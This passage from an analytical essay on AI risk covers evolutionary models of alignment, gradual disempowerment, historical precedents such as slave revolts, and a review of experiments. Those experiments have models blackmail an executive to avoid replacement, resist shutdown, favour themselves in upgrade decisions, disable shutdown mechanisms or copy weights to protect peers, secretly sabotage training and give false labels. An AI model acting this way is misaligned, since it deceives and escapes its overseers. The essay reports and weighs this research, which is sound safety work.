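People lose this protection if the AI can restore itself. In another set of simulations, Lo and Zhao raised human accuracy to 98 per cent but gave the AI some ability to recover alone. They ran the model 1,000 times from the same starting point, varying only the timing of failures. In 52 per cent of the runs, alignment reached the level people needed within ten human generations. The AI suffered five failures in the first human generation of one successful run, compared with only one in an unsuccessful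 run. Early failures helped people by slowing the AI down until there were enough people for their help to matter.

The simplest improvement is to reward aligned AI in normal cycles as well as rescue it after failures. In the worked case, a reward worth a third of an instance's normal output would make full alignment the best strategy. Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 combinations of assumed values with no self-restoration. Enough alignment emerged in 2.4 per cent of them without rewards, and in 36.4 per cent with a reward worth a fifth of normal output. Nobody knows the true values, so these percentages are not probabilities.

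### How the protection could wear away

Each condition for alignment can undermine itself. A lineage could spend its resources on its own backups and repair systems instead of on services to people. Once that spending gives more protection per unit of resources, selection favors it exclusively, and alignment falls straight to zero. Growth in the AI population can have a similar effect without any new technology, because if people can restore only a fixed number of systems, each system's chance of being restored shrinks as the population grows.

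People may also stop distinguishing helpful AI from unhelpful AI. Checking takes effort, and people who never check still benefit when others do. Lo and Zhao model this as competition between two inherited types of people. This is the least realistic part of their paper, since companies and governments change their policies much faster than human populations evolve. But the problem doesn't depend on inheritance, because a company that pays for careful evaluation also has higher costs than competitors that don't.

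Direct control helps only within limits. Suppose people restrict the spread of any AI they judge to be self-directed, but sometimes judge wrongly. If the penalty is too weak, self-directed systems carry on as before despite it. If it is too strong, mistaken judgements severely restrict honest systems, and systems that fake good behaviour or escape evaluation spread faster. Harsher penalties can therefore produce worse AI unless evaluations also improve, and when evaluations are poor enough, no penalty favours honest systems.

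Alignment that people produce through control can also fade once the control ends. If helping people uses 5 per cent of an AI's resources, failures are rare and people help all AIs equally, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed AI would fall to about 8 per cent of its starting value after 50 cycles. Lo and Zhao consider 50 cycles plausible for one human generation.

But selection can be slow. In the worked case, a lineage with the best share of aligned instances grows only about 1 per cent faster per cycle than one with none. Lo and Zhao found that populations could take hundreds or thousands of cycles to get close to the share that selection favours. For a long time, the behaviour people see could depend more on how developers trained AI than on selection. This gives people time to act, but it also means that good behaviour today is weak evidence of how AI will behave in the long run.

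The model assumes that instances act independently. If all the instances in a lineage acted together, the lineage couldn't have a mix of aligned and unaligned instances, and selection would favour either full alignment or none. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The model's most useful result, which doesn't depend on the numbers, is that an AI which needs people has no reason to help them unless helping changes how they treat it.

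### When AI designs its own successors

Biological mutations are random and mostly small, whereas an AI that designed its successor could change almost everything at once. Boudry and Friederich think this makes natural selection less important, since a superintelligence would plan its own development rather than leave it to a blind process. But several AIs could each plan their successors and still compete for the same computers, in which case selection would act on the plans.

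Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist, models this situation in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. He replaces the random wandering of biological evolution with an endlessly branching tree of programs, where each program branches to the successors it might design. The process never returns to an earlier program. People set each program's fitness, meaning the computing power its descendants get, but they don't control which descendants the program designs.

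In biology, a theorem by Ronald Fisher shows that selection never lowers average fitness if there are no mutations. Harris shows that the fitness of self-designing AI needn't rise and could even fall towards zero. A program might be excellent at its job but bad at designing successors. Its long-run success depends on how well its descendants design their own descendants, so a mediocre program that designs good designers can outcompete it.

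Fitness rises to the highest level the programs can reach if two further conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some minimum chance of producing a line of successors that stay like itself. A successful design can then persist instead of disappearing in the next round of changes.

That would be good news only if fitness matched what people want. Suppose people decide which AIs to expand by talking to them and judging the results. An AI can then gain computing power by being more capable or by fooling its judges. Harris shows that if both add to fitness, evolution selects for both. An AI that is capable and deceptive does better than one that is only capable or only deceptive, so greater capability doesn't eliminate deception.

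Harris suggests allocating computing power according to objective results, such as performance on a well-defined task, instead of human opinion. This would help with work a computer can check, like a mathematical proof, but less with deciding whether an AI gives good advice or cares about people, which often only human judgement can test. The model leaves out communication between AIs and doesn't let them adapt their designs to how people behave, so it may understate how well they could learn to fool their judges.

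### Losing influence without any reproduction

People could lose their place even if AI never evolved in the biological sense. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a gradual disempowerment that happens through institutions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes their account as covering three parts of society. In the economy, AI takes over people's jobs and then their role in economic decisions. In culture, AI produces a growing share of what people read and watch, and some of it exploits their weaknesses. In politics, an AI-run state becomes efficient but leaves citizens no way to take part. Institutions slowly stop serving people, and the change becomes practically impossible to reverse.

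This argument, like Butler's, is about dependence, but here institutions depend on people. A government that needs workers to pay taxes and soldiers to obey orders has practical reasons to keep them reasonably content. If it got its revenue from automated companies and its security from machines, it would have fewer such reasons. People would lose their influence even if the same AI model ran everything for fifty years without changing. So evidence that AI doesn't evolve would weaken the arguments of Hendrycks and Harris but not this one.

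Jedlička mainly objects that such accounts leave out how societies react. He criticizes both Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes smaller harms from AI building up until society collapses. He argues that both describe feedback that makes the problem worse, such as one weakened institution weakening another, but no feedback that slows it down. In their accounts, people seem to move towards catastrophe without striking, protesting or forming new political parties.

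Jedlička thinks what people believe about AI could matter as much as what AI does. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expected AI to take away their influence might organize against it long before it could. He calls a sudden social break of this kind a "social singularity". He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, some users to become attached to it, and others to resist it because they feel someone is forcing it on them.

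This is a good objection to any account that treats the outcome as certain, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. If one country restricted AI, work could move to another, and the first country's government might then face pressure to lift the restrictions. Resistance could also turn violent, as it does in *R.U.R.* Social conflict could stop replacement or turn it into a war that people fight using obedient machines. Jedlička concludes that more futures are possible than the gradual accounts allow.

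### If people choose to be replaced

Some people might give up their place willingly. The least deliberate way is to become so dependent on machines that they forget how to live without them. Lo and Zhao include a small model of this in an appendix. People can keep skills that work without AI, which puts them at a disadvantage while AI is working, or rely on AI and risk disaster when it fails. Under selection, the share of people who stay independent equals the chance of a failure in each human generation divided by the size of that disadvantage. If the chance is 3 per cent and the disadvantage is 30 per cent, one person in ten stays independent. As AI becomes more reliable, fewer people can manage without it, and people as a group become less able to control it.

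Dependence isn't always bad. Most people already can't grow their own food, and they live longer than their ancestors who could. But a society might lose a skill it needs to correct its machines or survive their failure, and notice only afterwards.

People could also merge with machines. Someone might replace a damaged hand, then a failing heart, then get a memory implant, and eventually replace their brain piece by piece. If everyone did this, the human species would end without anyone being killed. Supporters could say nobody had lost anything, because each person agreed to every step and kept their memories and relationships. Calling this a loss of human control would also be odd if those people still governed the world.

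Critics can reply that the final machine might only believe it was the original person. Many small changes can add up to a large one, and philosophers disagree about whether a person survives it. Competition might also make the choice less free. If employers came to expect memory implants, people who refused them could be left without work, even though each step looked voluntary.

The most radical view is that AI successors would be no loss even if no human survived in any form. *darwin among the machines*, a web essay that takes its title from Butler's letter, traces the idea of technological successors from Butler to today's transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond human limits. Butler imagined machines free of jealousy, greed and shame, with far more self-control than people. Someone who takes this seriously can argue that belonging to the human species has no value in itself,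 and that the world would be better if AI had more knowledge, more kindness and better lives than humans do. They can also compare AI to children, whose parents expect to be outlived and don't usually think of this as a defeat.

One problem is that the successors might not have lives that matter to them. Heylighen argues that language models can't feel or suffer because they have no vulnerable body to maintain. If he is right and later AI is no different, replacing people with it would leave a world full of activity that nobody could enjoy. But as Bales points out, nobody can rule out conscious AI, and this uncertainty is a strong reason not to risk humanity's future on whether AI is conscious.

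Children don't usually need their parents' house and food supply at once, whereas AI might need the land and energy that living people depend on. Replacement also raises a problem of consent, because a person can choose to give up their own future, but a few enthusiasts or companies can't make that choice for eight billion others.

Even someone who would welcome AI successors has a reason to oppose replacement through competition. Competition selects for whatever traits help AI spread, which might be low cost, persistence or skill at impressing customers. It wouldn't select for kindness or the capacity for happiness unless they helped too. Anyone who wanted worthy successors would have to choose them carefully, and people can do that only while they are still in control.

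## What past revolts, extinctions and displacements show

None of the three catastrophes has happened, so people who expect them often argue from precedents, though each precedent supports only part of its model. LaBossiere infers from human revolts that exploited machines would rebel. Writers on superintelligence point to animals that people destroyed without hating them, and writers on replacement point to horses, which machines displaced from work.

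### How often enslaved people rebelled

Enslaved people were persons, and their revolts were just. People disagree about whether to compare them with machines. Slaveholders treated people as equipment, and the comparison can seem to do the same, especially if machines turn out to have no interests. Someone who thinks future AIs could be persons might reply that refusing the comparison risks repeating the slaveholders' mistake. The narrower question here is when people who had every reason to rebel were able to.

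Slave ships provide the best figures. Behrendt, Eltis and Richardson (2001), in *The Costs of Coercion*, found that about 8.6 per cent of slave ships returning to the French port of Nantes had experienced a revolt or an attack, and estimated that 8 to 10 per cent of all slaving voyages had some kind of insurrection. Other counts are much lower. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Resisting Slavery*, Richardson found 392 shipboard revolts in data on more than 27,000 voyages, or about 1.5 per cent. PsyPost's *The collective action problem helps explain lack of revolts* gives 2 per cent. The lower numbers are probably too low, because the records have gaps and voyages with unrecorded revolts are counted as having had none.

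Even at the higher rate, about nine voyages in ten had no revolt, although the captives on all of them had reason to rebel. Almost two thirds of the revolts happened while ships were still in African waters. Revolts were more common on less crowded ships and on ships carrying women and children. Crews thought women were docile, so they restrained them less and often kept them near the weapons, which the women could pass to the men.

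Marcum and Skarbek (2014), in *Why didn't slaves revolt more often during the Middle Passage?*, explain the pattern as a collective action problem. Everyone on board would gain if a revolt succeeded, but those who started it risked torture and death, so each captive had a reason to let others go first. In data on 5,946 voyages from 1750 to 1775, they found more revolts where there were fewer captives, who could more easily see who was taking part. A shared language and culture also helped. Captains knew this and bought people from different regions, much as Domin plans to do with robots in *R.U.R.*

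Revolt rates also varied by region. Captives from Upper Guinea, in the far west of Africa, made up about 10 per cent of the total but accounted for 40 per cent of revolts. Those from the Congo basin and Angola made up nearly half the total and accounted for 10 per cent of revolts. Revolts per captive were therefore about twenty times as common among people from Upper Guinea as among those from the Congo basin and Angola. Ship size alone is unlikely to explain this difference. Richardson suggests that political order was breaking down in Senegambia, part of Upper Guinea, and that slavers were taking people whom local custom had previously protected.

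### Grievance or opportunity

In *From Rebellion to Revolution* (1979), the historian Eugene Genovese agreed with an earlier scholar, Herbert Aptheker, that slavery was the cause of slave revolts. But slavery lasted for centuries, so it can't explain why a revolt came in one year and not another. A review in *The New York Review of Books* lists eight conditions that Genovese connected with revolts, most of which have a loose equivalent in AI.

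| Condition | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|
| Black people heavily outnumbered white people | Many AI agents for each human supervisor |
| Large plantations | Many agents working on one system |
| Mountains, forests or swamps to hide in | Computers that the owners don't monitor |
| More people born in Africa than in the Americas | None |
| Absent owners | Little human oversight |
| Conflict within the ruling class | Rival companies or states that might help the rebels |
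| Economic distress and famine | None, unless AIs have interests that hardship could harm |
| Room for independent leaders | Agents that direct other agents |

Of these conditions, only economic distress is mainly a source of grievance. The others mostly made revolts easier to organize or harder to suppress. They help explain why Jamaica, where black people outnumbered white people ten to one, had larger revolts than the American South, where white people were a majority in all but two states. But they are poor predictors of individual cases. The coast of South Carolina and Georgia had large plantations, absent owners and about nine enslaved people for every white person, yet it had only one major revolt in nearly two hundred years, the Stono Rebellion of 1739.

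Jamaica's revolt of 1831 allows a better test, because historians disagreed about whether worsening treatment had caused it. Deaths among enslaved Jamaicans had exceeded births by a growing margin, which suggested harsher conditions. Ward (2022), in *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32*, separated people born in Africa from those born on the island. The African-born were dying of old age, since Britain had banned the slave trade in 1807. Among the island-born, births were keeping up with deaths by the late 1820s, and more young children were surviving. Fewer people than average had run away from the estates that later rebelled.

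Ward concludes that politics explains the revolt better than the treatment of enslaved people does. Opponents of slavery in Britain had begun to demand immediate emancipation, and when news of this reached Jamaica, many enslaved people believed that freedom was theirs to take. Baptist congregations, whose enslaved leaders worked with little supervision from missionaries, gave them a way to organize.

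The great revolts in Saint-Domingue in 1791, Barbados in 1816, Demerara in 1823 and Jamaica in 1831 all followed a reduction in the local garrison. In more than twenty revolts and conspiracies between 1789 and the early 1830s, the rebels argued that a law had already freed them or shortened their working week. Such a rumour increased grievance, because it meant that local masters were cheating them, and opportunity, because it meant that a distant government might take their side. Opportunity explains the timing of revolts better than changes in treatment do, but only because the grievance was always there.

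### Why most revolts failed and Haiti's succeeded

Most rebels faced better-armed opponents who could bring in reinforcements. At sea, even those who captured a ship rarely got home, and African slavers often seized the ships that did return and sold the people aboard again.

Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, was different. According to EHNE's *An Organized Revolt?*, the French Revolution had split the white colonists into two factions, each accusing the other of arming the slaves. The rebel leaders were coachmen, foremen and craftsmen who knew about these divisions. Many of their followers were former prisoners of war from Africa who already knew how to fight. The neighbouring Spanish colony traded the rebels munitions for plunder.

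The early demands of the slaves who revolted in Saint-Domingue were modest. One leader, Jean-François Papillon, offered to persuade the rebels to go back to work in return for an amnesty, freedom for 50 leaders and 400 officers, and an end to whipping and solitary confinement. The colony didn't abolish slavery until August 1793, after two years of war.

Foreign armies then failed to reverse the result. Britain sent about 20,000 soldiers and a few thousand German mercenaries between 1793 and 1798, and Geggus reports that 60 per cent of them died, usually of yellow fever. Napoleon's later expedition began with two thirds of the French navy and lost within eighteen months. The historian Girard lists the rebels' courage, guerrilla warfare, yellow fever and France's renewed war with Britain among the usual explanations. He adds mistakes by the French commanders at sea. Haiti became independent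 in 1804. Brown University's *Revolution* calls this the world's only successful slave revolt, which is right if success means gaining an independent country. But *If We Must Die* (Taylor, 2009) describes captives who occasionally took over a ship and returned to freedom.

Slaveholders mostly responded to revolts with force. They burned rebels slowly or hanged them alive in chains, and after Nat Turner's revolt in Virginia in 1831, white people killed scores of black people who had taken no part. After Jamaica's revolt of 1760, which *Tacky's Revolt* (Brown, 2020) treats as one campaign in a wider Atlantic war, the planters banned an African religion and tied civil rights more closely to whiteness. According to History News Network, they concluded that repression worked. Better treatment was less common and didn't always prevent further revolts. Curaçao issued its first broad rules on the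 treatment of enslaved people after a revolt in 1795, but had another large rising in 1800.

Failed revolts could still do some good. Ship owners doubled their crews to guard against them, and Richardson estimates that the added expense spared about a million Africans from being shipped. The Jamaican revolt lasted only weeks and led to the deaths of about 500 enslaved people, but it helped persuade Parliament to abolish slavery in 1833.

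### What carries over to machines

If AIs ever had a grievance, this history suggests monitoring how easily they could organize and not relying on small improvements in their treatment. It also suggests that calm is weak evidence of contentment. Even after Nat Turner's revolt, a Virginia legislator described the state's slaves as happy and harmless.

But history can't tell us whether AIs would have a grievance, because slaveholders didn't design what their captives wanted.

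Organizing could also be much easier for AIs. Captives had to work out whom to trust, often in several languages. Copies of one model share the same weights, so each could predict fairly well what the others would do, and a copy that cared only about a common goal might not mind being deleted for it. The collective action problem would then mostly disappear. Companies that use the same model everywhere are doing the opposite of what the slave captains did. AIs might also need only minutes for preparations that took people weeks of secret meetings.

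Shared weights also give the owners an advantage that slaveholders did not have. They can put one copy through thousands of simulated chances to revolt, and if it revolts in any of them, they can retrain the model and replace every copy.

### Extinction as a by-product

Steller's sea cow was a giant relative of the manatee that lived around the Commander Islands, off the coast of Kamchatka. The naturalist Georg Steller came across it in 1741, when he was shipwrecked there. The Russian hunters who followed him came for sea otter fur and ate the sea cows, which were extinct by 1768.

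Biologists disagree about how this killed off the species. *Modelling the extinction of Steller's sea cow* (Turvey and Risley, 2006) used hunting records to estimate that people killed sea cows at more than seven times the sustainable rate, and concluded that hunting alone was enough to cause the extinction. *Sea otters, kelp forests, and the extinction of Steller's sea cow* (Estes, Burdin and Doak, 2016) argues that the species would have died out even if nobody had hunted it. Otters eat sea urchins, so with the otters gone, the urchins would have stripped the kelp that sea cows ate.

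Either way, nobody set out to exterminate the sea cow.

The sea cows' extinction supports the claim that extermination doesn't require hatred, but it doesn't show that people would be easy to exterminate. Sea cows bred slowly, lived in one small area and couldn't understand what was happening to them, whereas people live on every continent and would fight back. Rats have survived centuries of deliberate attempts to get rid of them, so a species' vulnerability can matter more than whether anyone wants it dead.

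Australia's rabbits are a closer comparison for engineered pathogens than the sea cow. In 1950 scientists released the myxoma virus to control them, and at first it killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Milder strains soon took over, because a rabbit that lived longer had more time to pass on the virus. The surviving rabbits also bred more resistant descendants, and Australia still has plenty of rabbits. A superintelligence could learn from this, release several pathogens at once and send machines after the survivors before anyone could adapt. But that would take abilities no past exterminator had, so the precedent can't show that it would work.

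The hunters' motives could also change. Sea otters nearly died out as well, but in 1911 Russia, Japan, Britain and the United States signed a treaty that restricted the hunt, and the otters recovered. An AI that cared even slightly about people might likewise spare them if doing so took few resources.

### What happened to working horses

The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). Steam railways had taken over long journeys, but horses were still needed to move goods to and from the stations. The internal combustion engine then took over the short journeys and the ploughing, and by 1924 fewer than two million working horses were left. The United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900 and about three million by 1960.

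Clark points out that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that wage was too low to pay for the horse's feed. Comparative advantage likewise implies that people can find work at some wage, but not that the wage will be enough to live on.

Economists disagree about whether people are in the same position as horses. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, argue that they aren't, because automation has always come with new and more complex tasks that people, unlike horses, could learn. This explains the past two centuries well, but it depends on people remaining better than machines at the new tasks. An AI that learned them faster would remove that advantage.

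*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the same disagreement. It ranks tasks by how much computation they need and assumes that machines automate progressively harder ones. Wages can keep rising if there is always a large supply of harder tasks, but if there is a limit to how hard human tasks get, wages collapse once machines reach it. Nobody knows which is true, and today's wages can't settle the question because wages could rise for a long time in either case.

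Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2015), in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, stress other differences between people and horses. People can own the machines and vote, and they often want other people to provide certain services. A horse owned nothing, and its owner decided whether it would breed. These are strong reasons to expect people to do better than horses, at least for a while. But many people own very little, and gradual disempowerment would make their votes count for less.

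AI could also displace people faster than tractors displaced horses. Factories had to build every tractor, and each farmer had to decide to buy one. Once an AI can do a kind of office work, its developer can copy it to wherever there are enough chips and update every copy when its weights are improved. Physical work would change more slowly because it needs robots. Designed motives matter less in displacement than in a revolt, since engines displaced horses without having any motives.

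### The limits of historical analogy

People usually choose these precedents because they ended badly. Someone who expected a good outcome could choose dogs, which have benefited from living with a more intelligent species, or the many workers whose descendants found better jobs after machines replaced them. Counting all the cases would make catastrophe look less likely, because most slaving voyages had no revolt, most species that people encountered are still alive, and most new machines didn't leave people permanently without work.

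Such counts would still be a poor basis for estimating a probability, because they come from a world in which no worker could copy itself, no hunter could think thousands of times faster than its prey, and no machine could do every job. The precedents are more useful for identifying what a model depends on, such as whether the rebels can organize, whether the victims can adapt, and whether a worker's wage covers the cost of staying alive.

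## Experiments on overwork, shutdown and replacement

Researchers can put an AI through the same situation thousands of times and change one thing at a time, whereas nobody can rerun the Jamaican revolt of 1831 with better treatment of the enslaved workers or a bigger garrison. Since 2025, researchers have overworked language models, threatened to replace them and told them to shut down.

A model that misbehaves in such a test might be reacting to how people treat it, as a rebel would. It might be protecting a goal it couldn't pursue after a shutdown, as the argument about superintelligence predicts. Or it might be playing a persona, a character it takes on from its training data and the situation. To distinguish these causes, an experiment has to change one while holding the other two fixed, and few experiments do this.

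### Overworked models

*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Imas, Hall and Nguyen, 2026) is the most direct test of how treatment affects AIs. The researchers told each AI that it was "Worker C" on a team of four and asked it to summarize a technical document according to strict rules. They varied four things across 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

1. In half the sessions, the manager accepted the work quickly and gave clear feedback. In the other half, the manager rejected adequate work through five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong.
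2. After the task, the AI learned how the team had shared out its pay in credits. Either everyone got the same, better performers got more, a coin flip decided, or a system operated by a human got more.
3. The manager was either respectful or curt.
4. Half the AIs heard nothing about consequences. The other half heard that poor performers might be "shut down and replaced".

The researchers tested all 32 resulting combinations. Each AI then answered survey questions about politics and work on a scale from 1 to 7, and wrote tweets and opinion articles about its experience.

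Models that had done the repetitive work were more likely to express doubt about the legitimacy of the system they worked in. Their answers shifted most towards agreeing that society needs radical restructuring. "Unionize" and "hierarchy" were the political words that best distinguished their writing from that of models with easy work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also expressed more support for redistribution and labour unions, was more critical of inequality, and was more likely to say that AI companies owe their models fair treatment. The other two models did not change on these points.

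The shifts were small, between 0.1 and 0.3 points, or about 2 to 5 per cent of the scale. They look larger when compared with the normal variation in the answers. The largest standardized effect was for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose average legitimacy score fell by 0.6 standard deviations. Researchers often call an effect of that size medium to large, but a small shift can produce one if a model gives nearly the same answer every time.

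The researchers were surprised that pay and the manager's manner made no large difference, and they give no separate result for the threat of replacement. If the models had a grievance, we might expect losing pay on a coin flip to matter at least as much as tedious revisions. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the rejections went on for most of a session, whereas an AI learned about its pay only once. The repetitive sessions also had more rounds than the easy ones, so a fairer comparison would include sessions with as many rounds but useful feedback.

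An AI normally forgets a session once it ends, so companies often let their agents save notes for later. In a follow-up of 320 sessions, Imas and colleagues asked AIs to write a short note to a future instance of themselves. New instances then read the notes and did the easy work. On average, those that read notes from overworked AIs still showed the shift in views. The notes rarely mentioned politics, but they nearly always described the working conditions. In one, Gemini 3 Pro told its reader to "remember the feeling of having no voice".

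The experiment measured only the models' statements. It didn't test whether an overworked AI would do worse work, damage anything or organize with others, although the researchers plan to study shirking and sabotage. They don't claim that the models are conscious, and they suggest that the models may have adopted personas of people who do that kind of work. They also found clear signs in some of the writing that models had identified the situation as a study. Many people would also suspect a study if they were given a political survey right after an hour of pointless revisions.

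A reader objected in a comment under the post that human workers' views rest on material interests and economic dependence, which the models don't have. On this account, the models recognized a familiar situation from their training data and completed the pattern. The experiment can't rule this out, because it changed the treatment and the role together. An AI whose manager keeps rejecting its work is being treated badly and is also in the position of a frustrated worker in a story.

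Real users do sometimes mistreat AI. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) examined about 777,000 English conversations from 2023 and estimated that 0.9 per cent of users' messages mistreated the assistant. The conversations came from a site where people test and compare models, so the rate elsewhere may differ. The count also doesn't show whether mistreatment changed how any model behaved later.

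### Blackmail to avoid replacement

The best-known experiment on replacement is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling email at a fictional firm, without varying how it treated them. The emails showed that an executive called Kyle planned to replace the AI that day and was having an affair. The AI could accept being replaced or use the affair to blackmail him.

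Anthropic separated two possible causes, the threat of replacement and a goal conflict. In a goal conflict, the AI's instructions gave it a goal, such as serving American interests, that the company had since abandoned. To test the goal conflict alone, Anthropic used a different story, in which the AI could leak confidential blueprints to a rival firm that shared its goal. The emails guaranteed that nobody would replace or restrict the AI, so leaking could not help it survive.

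The table gives results for six of the models, each from 100 runs.

| Model | Blackmail: threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leak: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |

With neither a threat nor a goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one leaked anything, in a single run.

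The idea that models blackmail to protect their goals fits GPT-4.1 well, because it resorted to blackmail only when it had a goal to protect. It fits Claude Opus 4 badly, because that model blackmailed Kyle in 86 per cent of runs even when nobody had given it a goal and, according to the emails, its replacement had the same priorities. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire to survive, faulty reasoning that the company needed the AI to survive, and distrust of the setup.

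The content of the goal mattered as well. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with eight goals. The model leaked documents in 84 per cent of runs when its goal was to promote individual autonomy, but in only 2 per cent when its goal was to put ethical principles first. A direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail rate from 96 per cent, but only to 37 per cent.

The main criticism is that the prompts steered the models towards blackmail, and Anthropic conceded much of this. Its researchers rewrote the prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They also blocked the honest options, for example by implying that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind. And they mentioned the affair close to the shutdown plan, so a model might assume it was meant to use the affair.

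Google DeepMind reported in March 2026 that the scheming to survive seen in earlier experiments came largely from prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). Without that language, which companies' real prompts hardly ever contain, the risk fell to almost nothing. *SchemeArena* (2026) also found that an explicit long-term goal made models scheme more than pressure did. Older models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, schemed in 74 to 81 per cent of cases when given such a goal.

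Both findings favour the explanation based on goals, but they don't explain why Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle without having a goal. They are only partly reassuring, since people want AI agents that can pursue long-term goals.

### Refusing to stop

A shutdown test can be much simpler, without a fictional affair or villain. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reviews what he considers the most comprehensive such test, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

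OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had been told to finish the problems and had no sign that the shutdown was for anything except interrupting them. When the instructions said to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in only 2 per cent of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent only when the instructions said that shutting down took priority over everything else.

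Researchers at Google DeepMind then made the instructions even clearer. Three leading models stopped resisting when the researchers explained that the models should ask for the next problem in order to shut down. They also stopped when told that the purpose of the shutdown was to wipe them and install a more capable system, a threat that should have made an AI that wanted to survive resist harder. The earlier resistance seems to have come from confusion about which instruction mattered more.

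Thorstad concludes that this is weak evidence that AI would resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake, because it comes from one harmless task and most of the persistent resistance came from one model. Both points are fair, but confusion could still be dangerous. For example, an AI running a power station could do a lot of damage if it misunderstood an order to stop and kept working, even if it had no wish to survive.

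### Arguing for both sides of an upgrade

Researchers can also test the effect of a model's role directly by asking the same model to play both parts. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a company must decide whether to replace its AI with one that scores slightly better on standard tests. Each model judged every scenario twice with the same figures, once as the AI already in use and once as the proposed replacement. A consistent judge would give the same answer both times.

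Their measure, the self-preservation rate, is the share of scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the old AI when it was the old AI and installing the new one when it was the new one. Most of the 23 models scored above 40 per cent. GPT-5.2 scored 61.3 per cent and a fast version of Grok 4 scored 77.7 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 3.5 per cent. A model that chose at random would score 25 per cent, but it would recommend against whichever AI it was just as often. Migliarini and colleagues found that pattern extremely rare.

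Models playing the old AI often invented switching costs that the scenario had never mentioned, then dismissed the same costs when playing the new AI. They did this most when the two systems were almost equally good and an excuse was easier to believe. The bias weakened when models had more time to reason. The score of one small model, Qwen3-8B, was 85.6 per cent when it answered at once and 41.6 per cent when it reasoned first. The bias also weakened when the prompt presented the new AI as a continuation of the old one.

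The results look more like advocacy than the lasting wish to survive that the name "self-preservation" suggests. The model defended whichever system the prompt had just assigned to it, though it wasn't really either one. An AI that cared about its own survival would have no reason to defend a fictional upgrade. The bias could still matter in practice, because when a company asks its AI whether to replace it, the AI really is the old system.

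### Protecting other models

A rebellion requires AIs to act for each other as well as for themselves. In early 2026, computer scientists at two University of California campuses tested whether a model would protect another model from shutdown. In the scenarios Kahn describes, one AI had to grade a second AI or manage the files containing its weights. Doing the job honestly would lead to the second AI's shutdown, and nobody had told the first AI to prevent this.

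All the models sometimes protected the other AI anyway, by raising its scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials in which it had previously worked well with the other AI. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to take part, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the other AI deserved an appeal.

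*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, the published version of the study, covers eight models and reports that they protected even AIs they recognized as uncooperative, though less often. Models also protected themselves more when another AI was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1 per cent of trials when alone and 31 per cent when with another AI.

An assigned goal can't easily explain this, because protecting the other AI interfered with the task. No one had mistreated the model that did the protecting, either. In Fortune (2026), the researchers suggest a general reluctance to harm other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". They also consider role-play, and say they don't know the cause.

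The researchers had not yet tested whether a model would cheat to stop a company from firing a human employee. If it protected people just as readily, the behaviour would look more like kindness taken too far than "solidarity".

Newer models have also objected to how people treat AI. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed models in a fictional AI company that was about to run a training procedure. The AI assistant had objected that the procedure would leave the trained model unable to say that it withdrew its consent, but managers had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the procedure in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Several other models also interfered, but nearly always told the team.

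This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing a grievance about the status of AI, but the same researchers found that models would also bend the rules for other causes. They asked Claude models to label records in which another Claude model had refused an order to help cause distress in AI systems or to help a government spy on its citizens. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a false label in 74 per cent of cases when it expected a true label to train future models not to refuse such orders. When only a false label would have that effect, the rate was 3 per cent. The model therefore seems to have been defending values it approved of, including but not limited to the welfare of AI.

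Lynch and colleagues looked for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour and ran most of them only 20 times per model. Their results show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is or which model is worst.

### The influence of stories about AI

By 2026, Anthropic attributed the blackmail mostly to Claude's training data. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

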